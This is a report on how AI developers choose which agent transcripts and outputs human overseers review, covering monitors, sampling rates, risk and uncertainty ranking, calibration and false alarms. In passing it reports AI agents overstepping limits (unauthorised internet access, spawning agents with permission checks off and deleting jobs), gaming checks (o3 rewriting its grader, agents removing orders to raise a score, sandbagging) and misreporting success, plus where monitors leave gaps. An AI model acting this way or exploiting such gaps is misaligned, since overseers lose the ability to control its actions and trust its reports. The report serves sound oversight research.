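# Choosing which AI outputs human overseers should review

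## Why only a few outputs get reviewed, and how they are chosen now

In human review of AI outputs, people read some of an AI system's outputs to judge whether they were harmful or wrong. An *output* here may be a single answer or the whole transcript of an agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by running commands and calling other programs. If the reviewer finds a fault, the company can stop the run, correct the system or ban a user. But AI systems write far faster than people read, so a person or a program has to pick the few outputs to review, and the rule for picking them determines which faults anyone has a chance of seeing.

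*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, collects the most detailed public figures on the shortage of human review. The figures cover agents that work inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August 2026. Its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week as potentially harmful, and people read about 50.

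Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues worked back to it from the rate of flags, which is one or two in every thousand transcripts. If 100,000 flags are two in a thousand, the agents produce 50 million transcripts a week; if they are one in a thousand, 100 million. The share that people read is then

50 ÷ 50,000,000 = 0.0001%, or 50 ÷ 100,000,000 = 0.00005%.

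That means between one in a million and one in two million transcripts reach a person. Even a transcript that a monitor has flagged has only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. The estimate combines numbers from two Anthropic documents and covers only the company's most-used internal platform. Elsewhere, the same authors give a much more cautious figure of "less than 0.01%". If the flag rate refers only to transcripts that the monitors actually read, any traffic they skip would make the share even lower.

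Pistillo and colleagues estimate that 0.001% to 0.01% of internal coding transcripts at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, go to human review. The trade publication IT Brief UK reported figures consistent with that range. Of tens of millions of transcripts in five months, about 1,000 set off moderate-severity alerts and went to safety and security staff. Many of those came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. The share is at least ten times Anthropic's, but it amounts to about 46 transcripts a week, almost the same reading load as Anthropic's. Two companies are weak evidence that this is the natural capacity of a small review team, and OpenAI's count also depends on where it set the threshold for an alert.

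Hiring more readers would help only to a limited extent. To resolve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question in mathematics, OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours. They generated 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Pistillo and colleagues estimate would take one person roughly 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time.

### From output to response

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how Anthropic and OpenAI choose outputs for human review. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything about how it does so.

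After an agent finishes its work, a *monitor*, usually another AI model, reads the transcript and flags it if something looks suspicious. Because this review is "offline", meaning it happens after the agent has acted, the monitor cannot prevent the first harm. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) separately discusses controls that stop an action before it takes effect.

Other AI models then filter the flagged transcripts, discarding those that look like false alarms and summarising the rest. At Anthropic this stage cuts 100,000 transcripts to 50, so most of the choosing happens here. It is also the stage outsiders know least about. A filter can discard a transcript that the monitor was right to flag. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how many of those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person.

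Anthropic used such filtering on a large scale in a one-off search described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations because a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. To look for further cases, staff first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%, that remained. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. The first scan was cheaper than having Claude review every transcript, but Claude never saw any incidents that the scan missed.

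Outputs that remain after filtering wait in a queue for human review, and their order may depend on a score. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a scoring method that Anthropic uses to find customers who misuse its models. After each of Claude's responses, the system appends a short instruction asking for a safety assessment. Claude then reports whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and whether Claude refused, and adds a one-sentence explanation and a priority score for human review. On the model Claude Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier labels potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. These numbers measure how well two automated systems agree, and a human reader might disagree with both. When nearly all conversations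 are harmless, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce many false alarms, which matters a good deal for ranking by risk.

Finally, a person reads the output, decides whether it is really a problem and chooses a response. Each stage takes time. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's reviews almost always happen within a week of the transcript. OpenAI has sometimes been much faster. In one incident, its monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reading three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours, much longer than choosing and finding the right transcript.

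The queue can also overflow. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at once. At 50 a week, reviewing them all would take 100 weeks, though the reviewers would presumably speed up in an emergency. The company would need a way to decide which flags to review first.

### What the monitors themselves read

The monitor often reads only a sample, though this report has so far assumed that it reads everything. Anthropic samples different kinds of internal traffic at very different rates. A security blogger's summary of the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the rates. In that list, a scaffold is the software around a model that lets it act as an agent, and a tool call is a model's request to run a command or another program. "Extended thinking" is reasoning that the model writes out before it answers.

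| Internal traffic | What the monitor sees | Share it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Extended-thinking responses from common agent scaffolds | Response only | All |
| Impactful tool calls from common coding-agent scaffolds | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Extended-thinking responses with signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
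| Everything else | Prompt and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

The sampling rates are based on a guess about where trouble will occur. The guess looks sensible on its face, since the monitors concentrate on traffic in which a model can change something in the world. Tool calls with a large impact are sampled at 1,250 times the rate of the traffic in the last row, and about half of the text from agent scaffolds at some point goes through the monitor that checks prompt and response together. But by the blogger's account, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all took place in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

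At that rate, even an automated monitor has a 1 in 500 chance of reading a given transcript. If ten transcripts show the same fault and the sampling is random, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or about 2%. The fault would have to appear in nearly 350 transcripts for the monitor to have an even chance of reading one, and the monitor would still have to recognise the fault.

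These rates are from February to July 2026 and have probably changed. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had extended offline monitoring to most other forms of internal agent use.

Some outputs never enter the review process. The same blogger says an Anthropic employee, whose AI use the company did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The agent started other agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. People found out when they noticed the jobs were missing. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to check.

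### Terms, and four ways to choose

The *pool* is the set of n outputs from which the reviewed ones are chosen. Its boundary deserves more thought than it usually gets, because no selection method can find what lies outside it. When Anthropic first looked for the cybersecurity incidents described above, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The search left out another set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and one of these contained the fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while assembling transcripts for an outside evaluator.

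The *review budget*, k, is the number of outputs that people can read in a period. When outputs differ greatly in length, it makes more sense to measure k in hours. Anthropic's k is about 50 a week, and its n could be either the 100,000 flagged transcripts or the 50 to 100 million transcripts they were flagged from. A "representative" selection would represent something very different depending on which n the designer has in mind.

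A *risk score*, r(i), is an estimate, usually from a monitor, of how likely output i is to be harmful or wrong. Nobody knows the true chance of failure, p(i), except in made-up examples. *Similarity*, s(i, j), measures how alike outputs i and j are on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means they are interchangeable for review.

There are four basic ways to choose which outputs to review. Selection by *risk* takes the k outputs with the highest risk scores. Selection by *uncertainty* takes those about which a model or monitor is least sure, because a human verdict should be most informative there. An output that the monitor rates as 50% likely to be faulty would be reviewed before one that it confidently rates as faulty. *Coverage* methods choose the outputs as a set, so that together they resemble as much of the pool as possible. An output's value then depends on what else is in the set, and a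 near-copy of something already chosen adds almost nothing. *Random* selection gives every output a known chance of review, which lets reviewers estimate how common a fault is in the whole pool. A review budget can also be split among these methods.

Anthropic chooses its weekly 50 transcripts mostly by risk. The company uses chance in deciding which traffic a monitor reads, but people see only the transcripts that the monitor flags, so an output that it reads and passes never gets human review by this route. This matters mainly if the monitor's mistakes follow a pattern. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch, in which case the faults people never see would be the ones the monitor is worst at finding.

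### An example with 100 outputs

A small invented example makes the methods easier to compare. Suppose a coding agent produces n = 100 transcripts in one day, and reviewers can review only k = 3 of them. The transcripts fall into four groups. Group A is routine edits, B is writing tests, C is changes to configuration files, and D is the two times the agent handled passwords.

| Group | Outputs | True chance of failure, each | Expected failures |
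|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| B | 30 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| C | 8 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| D | 2 | 0.60 | 1.2 |

Two outputs have a similarity of 1 if they are in the same group and 0 if they are not. Real outputs never divide this neatly, but the simplification means the arithmetic can be done by hand. The reviewers do not know the failure chances. At best they have risk scores, which may be wrong.

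The pool contains 2.8 failures on average. Group D makes up only 2% of the outputs but accounts for 1.2 of those failures (43%), so a good selection would include at least one output from D.

Suppose the reviewers draw three outputs at random, each output having the same chance. The probability that all three come from the 98 outputs outside D is

(98 × 97 × 96) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98) = 0.941,

so the draw includes a D output 5.9% of the time. If every day's pool looked like this one, reviewers would meet group D about once in 17 days. They would find 0.084 failures a day on average (3 × 0.028). It is far likelier, at 21%, that all three outputs come from group A. To have a better than even chance of seeing D, the reviewers would need to read 30 of the 100 outputs.

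The reviewers in the example read 3% of the pool, some 30,000 times the higher estimate for Anthropic, but this comparison can mislead. In a large pool, the chance that a random sample includes a given kind of output depends on how common that kind is and how many outputs people read, and hardly at all on the fraction of the pool they read. A random sample of 50 from many millions of transcripts would have about a 64% chance of including at least one from a group as common as D, which makes up 2% of the pool. For a kind of output that occurs once in a million, the chance would be 0.005%.

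## Decide what the review is for

Reviewers can't follow an instruction to review "the outputs that matter most" until someone decides what the review should achieve. For example, a random draw of three outputs usually misses group D, so it works poorly for catching failures, though it is a sound way to estimate how often the agent fails.

Auditors have the same problem with accounts. In *The Four Roles of Sampling in Auditing*, Ijiri and Kaplan (1969) imagined an inventory of 10,000 items, 200 of them with errors. An auditor who wants to estimate the error rate would ideally draw a sample of 100 with two errors. That sample is bad for an auditor who wants to correct errors, because someone with no auditing skill would find as many on average.

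In one example, an auditor has 300 checks to divide among 10,000 customer accounts, half of which have an error rate four times that of the other half. To estimate the overall error rate, the auditor should make 200 checks in the error-prone half and 100 in the other. To correct as many errors as possible, the auditor should make all 300 in the error-prone half. To verify as much money as possible, the auditor should use all 300 on the high-value accounts, whatever their error rate.

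### Five purposes

Human review of AI outputs has at least five possible purposes. In the table, S is the set of outputs that people review.

| Purpose | Objective | Method it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Catch as many failures as possible | Maximise the expected number of failures in S, which is the sum of p(i) | Risk |
| Find as many kinds of failure as possible | Maximise a score that rises less with each further failure of the same kind | Coverage, guided by risk |
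| Correct errors before they do harm | Maximise the expected harm that reviewing S prevents | Risk, adjusted for correctability, severity and cost |
| Estimate how often failures occur | Minimise the variance of the estimated rate, without bias | Random |
| Gather labels that improve the model or monitor | Minimise its errors after retraining on the verdicts for S | Uncertainty, with some coverage |

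If the purpose is to catch failures, every failure counts the same, so the best outputs to review are the k most likely to be faulty. In the example, these are the two outputs from D and one from C, with 0.60 + 0.60 + 0.05 = 1.25 expected failures, about 15 times as many as in a random draw. This choice also lowers the expected failure rate among the unread outputs from 2.8% to 1.6%. *Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) proves that, for a given pool and budget, a method that catches more errors always leaves a lower error rate among the rest.

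Reviewing the riskiest output first can be a mistake if reviewers learn from each result. Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2012) give an example with three items and two checks in *Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying*. Two items are linked, so either both are targets or neither is. Suppose the 
linked pair has a 0.3 chance of being targets and the third item has a 0.4 chance. Checking the third item first finds 0.7 targets on average. Checking a linked item first finds 0.88, because after a hit, the reviewer knows the other linked item is a target, and after a miss, they can still check the third item. Choosing the most likely target is always best only for the last check.

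Another aim is to find many *kinds* of failure. If an agent leaks a password in ten transcripts because of the same bug, those are ten failures of one kind. *ProbeLLM* (2026), on automated testing of language models, calls a single wrong output a "failure case" and a recurring pattern with a common cause a "failure mode". *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (Nguyen and Garnett, 2022) favors variety by scoring m finds of one kind as log(1 + m) and adding up the scores for all kinds. Five finds of one kind then score 1.79, while three of one kind and two of another score 2.48.

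The two aims can favour different methods on the same data. In one of Nguyen and Garnett's simulated drug searches, each method could test 500 compounds from a pool of more than 100,000, in which nine rare classes were worth finding. A method that weighted every find equally found 415 on average, and one that rewarded variety found 304. But the second method scored higher on the logarithmic score, with 21.1 against 13.8.

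Their approach requires a list of the kinds in advance, and nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI agent can fail. Coverage methods suit this purpose because they need only a measure of similarity. If the two D outputs in the 100-output example share a fault, they fail together or not at all, so the second can reveal nothing new. If the failures in each group also count as one kind, reading one output each from D, C and B finds 0.67 kinds of failure on average, against 0.65 for the set that catches the most failures. But if the D outputs fail independently, the second is worth reading because it adds a 0.24 chance of finding a fault that the first did not show.

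The riskiest outputs are a bad sample for estimating a failure rate. Reviewing both D outputs and one from C would suggest that the agent fails 42% of the time, when the true figure is 2.8%. Garnett and colleagues choose items deliberately for this purpose, but they rely on a statistical model to estimate the rate for the whole population, which random selection with known probabilities doesn't require.

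The US tax authority, the IRS, keeps estimation separate from catching errors. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), the agency runs targeted operational audits alongside a research programme that audits a stratified random sample of taxpayers. It uses only the research audits to estimate how much income individuals misreport, but they also provide training data for a model that helps choose the operational audits.

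Training labels are most useful where the model or monitor is unsure, which favours selecting outputs by uncertainty. Choosing outputs to measure a model requires a different rule. *Active Testing* (2021) reports that the principles for choosing good test items are "quite different" from those for choosing training items.

Human labels may not be the best training material. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared hate-speech classifiers on 278,000 German political TikTok comments. Those trained on large numbers of AI labels did better than those trained on human labels, at about a tenth of the cost, though people were still essential for evaluating the results. A comment is much easier to judge than a long agent transcript, so this may not carry over to monitors, but a company should check whether it does before using scarce review hours to produce training labels.

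### What a review is worth

Correcting errors before they do harm takes more than a risk score. A reviewer may be unable to fix the riskiest output, or may find that its error hardly matters. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking outputs by

review value = risk × correctability × severity ÷ review cost.

Correctability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how fully a review can correct the error. Suppose one of the D outputs has a risk of 0.60 and a severity of 10. It takes two hours to review, and its correctability is 0.1 because an outsider may already have used the leaked password. Its review value is 0.60 × 0.1 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.30. A configuration change from group C has a risk of 0.05 and a severity of 8, but a reviewer can check it in half an hour and can probably reverse it, so its correctability is 0.9. Its review value is 0.05 × 0.9 × 8 ÷ 0.5 = 0.72,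 so it should be reviewed first.

The result is only as accurate as the four numbers used to calculate it. It measures expected harm prevented only if 60% of outputs with a risk of 0.6 are faulty and a severity of 10 is ten times as bad as a severity of 1. Ranking by value per hour can also waste time when reviews differ in length. With two hours available, this ranking puts a one-hour review that prevents 3 units of harm ahead of a two-hour review that prevents 5, even if no other review fits in the remaining hour.

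The timing of review also matters, because offline review comes too late to prevent the first harm. For long tasks that people check along the way, *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (2026) concludes that the gaps between checks should stay the same or grow as the work proceeds, which usually means checking more often near the start.

Park and colleagues tested review value on 720 answers, half of them wrong. They built the answers from two public datasets, one of questions about financial tables and text and one of scientific claims, and inserted five types of error. One queue ranked the answers by risk alone. The other ranked them by the same risk score multiplied by estimates of correctability and severity. Every review counted equally toward a limit of 144 answers, or 20% of the total.

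Each queue received two scores, and lower is better for both. The *wrong-answer exposure ratio* is the share of wrong answers that nobody reviews. *Post-repair residual exposure* is the share still wrong after review, counting an error as repaired only if someone reviews it and the benchmark's rules class it as fixable.

| Queue | Wrong answers unreviewed | Still exposed after repair |
|---|---|---|
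| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| Risk alone | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |

With a good risk score, the two queues were bound to nearly tie in the first column. 144 reviews can't cover 360 wrong answers, so at least 60% of them must go unreviewed, and almost every review in both queues went to a wrong answer. But about 43 of the errors in the risk queue were fixable under the rules, compared with about 102 in the review-value queue.

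Much of that gain came from leaving other errors unread. This is what happened to each type in one run of the review-value queue:

| Type of error | Wrong answers | Assumed correctability | Assumed severity | Fixable under the rules | Left unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 60 | 1.00 | 1 | 60 | 7% |
| Reversed direction | 60 | 0.81 | 1 | 60 | 50% |
| Unsupported addition | 60 | 0.42 | 2 | 32 | 78% |
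| Wrong conclusion | 120 | 0.20 | 3 | 0 | 63% |
| Overstated scope | 60 | 0.09 | 2 | 0 | 100% |

Reviewers would see nearly all the wrong numbers, which are the least severe errors, and none of the overstated claims. When Park and colleagues weighted the unread errors by severity, ranking by risk alone did better, with an exposure of 0.549 compared with 0.668 under review value.

The size of the gain also depends on numbers that Park and colleagues set by hand. They calculated correctability by multiplying two ratings, one for whether the evidence shows what needs fixing and one for how clear the fix is. Raising both ratings by 0.2 eliminated the advantage (0.888 for review value against 0.881 for risk). The experiment also used a pool in which half the answers were wrong, which is unusual. With 5% wrong, review value still left less exposure after repair than risk did, but the gap halved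 (0.551 against 0.632). No human reviewers took part, so the experiment cannot show which errors people would manage to fix.

The definition of repair is a more serious problem for oversight, because the benchmark gives no credit for withholding a bad answer or passing it to someone else. A reviewer who can block an answer, stop an agent or ban a user can prevent harm without knowing how to correct the output. Correctability should therefore measure how much harm the reviewer can prevent by any available means. Many severe errors would then move back up the review queue.

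### When a verdict could change a decision

Review value is defined on the assumption that an output goes ahead if nobody reviews it. But a company can often act on the monitor's score without a human review, and then a review is worth doing only if its verdict could change what the company does. The *value of information* is the expected result of the best decision after the review, minus that of the best decision without it.

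Suppose the company loses 10 units when a faulty run continues and 1 when it stops a sound one. Without a review, the average loss from a run with failure chance p is 10p if it continues and 1 − p if the company stops it. The company chooses the option with the smaller average loss, and a review that always gives the right verdict prevents that loss. The review therefore saves 0.10 for an output in group A, 0.20 in B, 0.50 in C and 0.40 in D. Group C now comes first. The company would stop the D runs anyway, so a review could only rescue the sound ones. A review is worth most at p = 1/11, or about 9%, where stopping and continuing have the same average loss.

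*Act or Escalate?* (2026) uses a similar calculation to show that an agent should ask a person before acting whenever its confidence is below 1 − (cost of the person's time ÷ cost of an error). If an error costs 20 times as much as asking, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. Unlike a ranking, it also suggests how large the review budget should be.

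A reviewer can know much that the AI doesn't and still make no difference to the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, proved that if no possible human verdict would change the best action, the review has zero decision value, however much it improves the prediction. They also tested this on 500 chest X-rays read by an AI classifier and five radiologists. When both kinds of error counted equally and radiologists reviewed 10% of the cases, choosing cases by the expected improvement in the decision gained 0.088 points per case, compared with 0.074 for choosing by the classifier's uncertainty and 0.039 for choosing at random. When a correct all-clear counted five times as much as a correct finding, every practical method gained almost nothing. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and classifier disagreed most, the radiologist's reading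 didn't change the best decision in about 97%.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, apply the same reasoning to parts of a single review. They had AI models score about 3,400 machine-learning conference papers on ten aspects, such as originality and the rigour of the evidence. The task was to choose which aspects to ask people about in order to predict the reviewers' average overall score. In their simplest model, the value of asking about one aspect is

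(relevance to the final score)² × (variation in human judgement that the AI scores leave unexplained).

An aspect with a relevance of 0.2 and an unexplained variance of 4 has a value of 0.16. One with a relevance of 0.8 and an unexplained variance of 1 has a value of 0.64, although the AI predicts people's judgement of it much better. This is why asking about the aspects where AI and human disagreed most did worse than using the rules that estimated value.

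With the AI scores alone, predictions missed the reviewers' average by about 0.7 points. Adding one well-chosen human judgement reduced the error to below 0.55, and with the two GPT models, human judgements on two or three of the ten aspects were enough to match predictions from the full human assessment. Using the same aspects for every paper worked better than choosing them separately for each paper, apparently because 3,400 papers were too few to learn the more flexible rule.

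An AI model extracted the human judgements in this study from finished reviews, so nobody tested what people would say if asked about only two aspects. Tan and colleagues were also choosing questions about a paper, whereas an overseer has to choose among whole outputs. Still, if a reviewer can make the decision by answering two questions about a transcript instead of reading all of it, reviewers can check more outputs in the same time.

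## Ranking outputs by risk or uncertainty

Reviewing the k outputs with the highest risk scores is usually called top-k selection. Only the order of the scores affects which outputs people read, so a monitor that doubles every score still selects the same outputs.

In the 100-output example, ranking by true risk picks both D outputs and one of the eight C outputs, which tie for third place. Together, these three outputs have 1.25 expected failures. Breaking the tie at random is safest, because a fixed rule such as "oldest first" could leave the same sort of output unread every day.

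### Where risk and uncertainty differ

Suppose a monitor has to class each output as faulty or sound, and p is the probability it gives to "faulty". The *margin* is the gap between the two probabilities, |2p − 1|, and a small margin means high uncertainty. *Entropy* measures the same thing in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

It is 0 when the monitor is certain and 1 when p is one half. Four outputs show how the rankings differ:

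| p | Margin | Entropy | Place by risk | Place by uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 1 | 3 (tie) |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 4 | 3 (tie) |

The better order depends on what the company does without a review, as the value of information does. The output at 0.95 should come first if the company acts only after a human verdict, but not if it would stop that run anyway.

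In the 100-output example, both rankings choose the same three outputs. Uncertainty rises with risk until p = 0.5, so the two rankings can differ only if some outputs are more likely faulty than not. Where faults are rare, an accurate monitor would give few outputs a p above 0.5, so the choice between risk and uncertainty matters less than on a benchmark where half the answers are wrong.

With more than two classes, different uncertainty scores can rank outputs differently. For example, a monitor might assign three possible verdicts probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 for one output, and 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 for another. The first output has a margin of 0 between its top two probabilities and an entropy of 1 bit. The second has a wider margin, 0.25, but a higher entropy, 1.5 bits. The first output would therefore go to a person first if outputs were ranked by margin, but the second would if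 they were ranked by entropy.

Another approach is to measure disagreement, either by running one monitor many times on the same output or by running several different monitors. Averaging the scores can hide this disagreement. For example, if two monitors both give a score of 0.5, the average is the same as if one gives 0.95 and the other 0.05, but in the second case at least one monitor is badly wrong, and a human verdict would show which.

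### Calibration

A score is *calibrated* if it matches how often outputs with that score are faulty. For example, about 70% of the outputs scored 0.7 should be faulty. Ranking by risk works without calibration as long as the scores put the outputs in the right order. Ranking by uncertainty needs calibration because it puts the outputs scored closest to 0.5 first. If a monitor gives 0.5 to outputs that are faulty 5% of the time and 0.9 to outputs that are faulty half the time, this ranking puts the first group ahead of the second, even though the second is more uncertain.

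Scores that are calibrated on a test set may also be miscalibrated in real use. Suppose half the outputs in a test are faulty, and among those scored 0.9 there are nine faulty outputs for every sound one. If only 1 output in 10,000 is faulty in real use, and the scores separate faulty from sound outputs as well as before, the odds that an output scored 0.9 is faulty become 9 × 1/9,999, or a risk of about 0.09%.

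### When faults are rare

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI monitors, uses two standard error rates. The *miss rate* is the share of faulty outputs that a monitor fails to flag, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of sound outputs that it flags. The chance that a flagged output is faulty, known as *precision*, depends on both rates and on how common faults are.

If 100 of a million outputs are bad, a monitor that catches 90% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones will produce 90 correct flags and 9,999 false alarms. Only about 0.9% of the flagged outputs are bad. A reviewer who checked 50 flagged outputs at random would find about 0.45 bad ones on average and would have a 64% chance of finding none.

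The monitor still helps a great deal, since 50 random reviews of the whole pool would find only 0.005. But its usefulness to reviewers depends heavily on the base rate, the share of outputs that are bad:

| Bad outputs in the pool | Flags that are real | Bad outputs found in 50 random flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 49.5 |
| 8% | 88.7% | 44.3 |
| 2% | 64.7% | 32.4 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 4.1 |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 0.45 |

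Which row applies depends on what counts as bad. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the AI research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 real coding sessions. About 2% contained a severe case of an agent overstating its success, and about 2% contained a severe case of an agent evading monitoring. Deliberate attempts to sabotage a company's systems are presumably much rarer.

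Reviewers can find more faulty outputs by starting with the highest-scoring flags than by drawing flags at random. Their results then depend on the very top of the ranking, which common measures of monitor quality barely reflect. One such measure, AUROC, is the chance that a random faulty output scores higher than a random sound one. A monitor that scores every faulty output above 99% of the sound ones but below the other 1% has a high AUROC of 0.99. In the pool of a million, though, it would rank 9,999 sound outputs ahead of the first faulty one, so a reviewer with time for 50 would find no faulty outputs.

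*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold that catches the most faults while keeping the false-alarm rate below a fixed limit. According to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), review capacity sets that limit in practice. For 50 reviews to cover every flag from a million outputs, the false-alarm rate has to be below about 0.005%. Anthropic has 50 weekly reviews for at least 50 million transcripts, so the rate there would have to be no more than one in a million. A test with 1,000 sound outputs can't show whether a monitor meets either limit, because even a monitor with a 0.005% rate would raise a false alarm in only about one in 20 such tests.

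### False alarms in tests of agent monitors

In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. The details in this news item match *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), a study that tested AI models as auditors of agent transcripts. The transcripts, which people had labelled for misbehaviour, came from a dataset by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models.

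Hall and Thompson tested models including GPT-5, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 4.8 on two kinds of misbehaviour. In *reward hacking*, an agent cheats to get a better score. In one case, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded its work so that the work always passed. In *sandbagging*, an agent hides what it can do. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. The sandbagging figure may not carry over to real cases, because most of the examples came from models that were told to sabotage the task, and the instructions were later edited out of their reasoning.

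The news item's ratio of false alarms to catches is informative only alongside the base rate of misbehaviour. If about 3% of transcripts were bad, an auditor that catches 98% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags 5% of good ones would produce three false alarms for every two catches. If 1 in 10,000 were bad, it would produce about 500 false alarms for each catch. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. Even the estimate needs a correction for false alarms, because this auditor would flag about 5% of transcripts even if none were bad.

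*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict an unethical action before it happens. Under its fairly lenient standard, a useful monitor must miss no more than 25% of unethical cases, and at least 70% of its flags must be correct when 8% of cases are unethical. A monitor that missed 25% of unethical cases would need a false-alarm rate below 2.8% for 70% of its flags to be correct. None of the models balanced misses and false alarms well enough for reliable use.

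Many false alarms come from agents that fail without cheating. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, had a small agent match orders to delivery records. Its visible score was the share of listed orders it marked complete, so it could cheat by removing difficult orders from the list or marking them complete without evidence. In 60 runs, the agent tried one of these tricks 14 times and failed without cheating 35 times.

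| Monitor | Cheating attempts flagged, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told which two actions count as cheating | 13 | 20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to judge by the effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to judge by the effect on the score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, no AI | 14 | 1 |

Changing the prompt for the small Llama model mostly traded one kind of error for the other, while the more capable Gemini model did better on both together. The rules did best, partly because they closely follow the definitions that Kezendirane used to label the runs. Still, a simple rule is an inexpensive way to find faults that a company already knows how to describe, and it leaves more of the monitor's flags for other faults.

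### Sending uncertain answers to people

The best direct evidence for ranking by uncertainty comes from fact-checking. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, each reliably labelled as accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged every sentence 50 times. Its rating for each sentence was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of usable runs that agreed with that verdict. This confidence score measures disagreement in a similar way to the measures described above.

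The AI was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual human raters were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote of the raters was right on 80.6%. Using the human vote where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or less, and the AI's answer everywhere else, raised accuracy to 89.3%, higher than the AI or the human vote alone. People reviewed 280 sentences under this rule, about 15% of the total. On those sentences, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority was right 71.3% of the time.

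The difference comes to about 30 more correct verdicts. Reviewing the 280 sentences took roughly 1,500 ratings (5.5 per sentence on average), or about 60 hours of work. The gain is probably also slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 0.62 threshold from those that worked best on the same data. However, a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone.

The AI's confidence predicted its errors well. About 111 of the 280 low-confidence ratings were wrong, whereas a random sample of 280 would contain about 34 errors. But the AI made about 236 errors in total, so more than half of them, about 125, were among the more confident ratings that no person would check. Finding those errors requires a different search method.

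When raters on the low-confidence sentences could see the AI's search results and selected evidence, the accuracy of the combined system rose to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on it too much. As raters gained practice, even the evidence alone stopped helping.

Routing by confidence can help only if people are right on some of the outputs that the AI gets wrong. A follow-up, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), found that people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that combining human and AI judgements added just 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy. Before spending its review budget this way, a company should check how accurate its reviewers are on the outputs that are hardest for its monitor.

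### Learning which answers need correction

Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, studied how to choose answers for an editor who can confirm or correct them. They proved that, when the probabilities are known, the best policy is to select an answer if

chance of a correction > α + β × cost of the review.

Here α is a minimum risk that limits needless reviews, and β is the extra risk required for each unit of cost. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.10 per hour, an answer that takes half an hour to check is reviewed only if its risk is above 0.15, and one that takes three hours only if its risk is above 0.40. If α is 0, the rule amounts to ranking outputs by risk divided by cost, as Park and colleagues' review value does when severity and correctability are equal across outputs.

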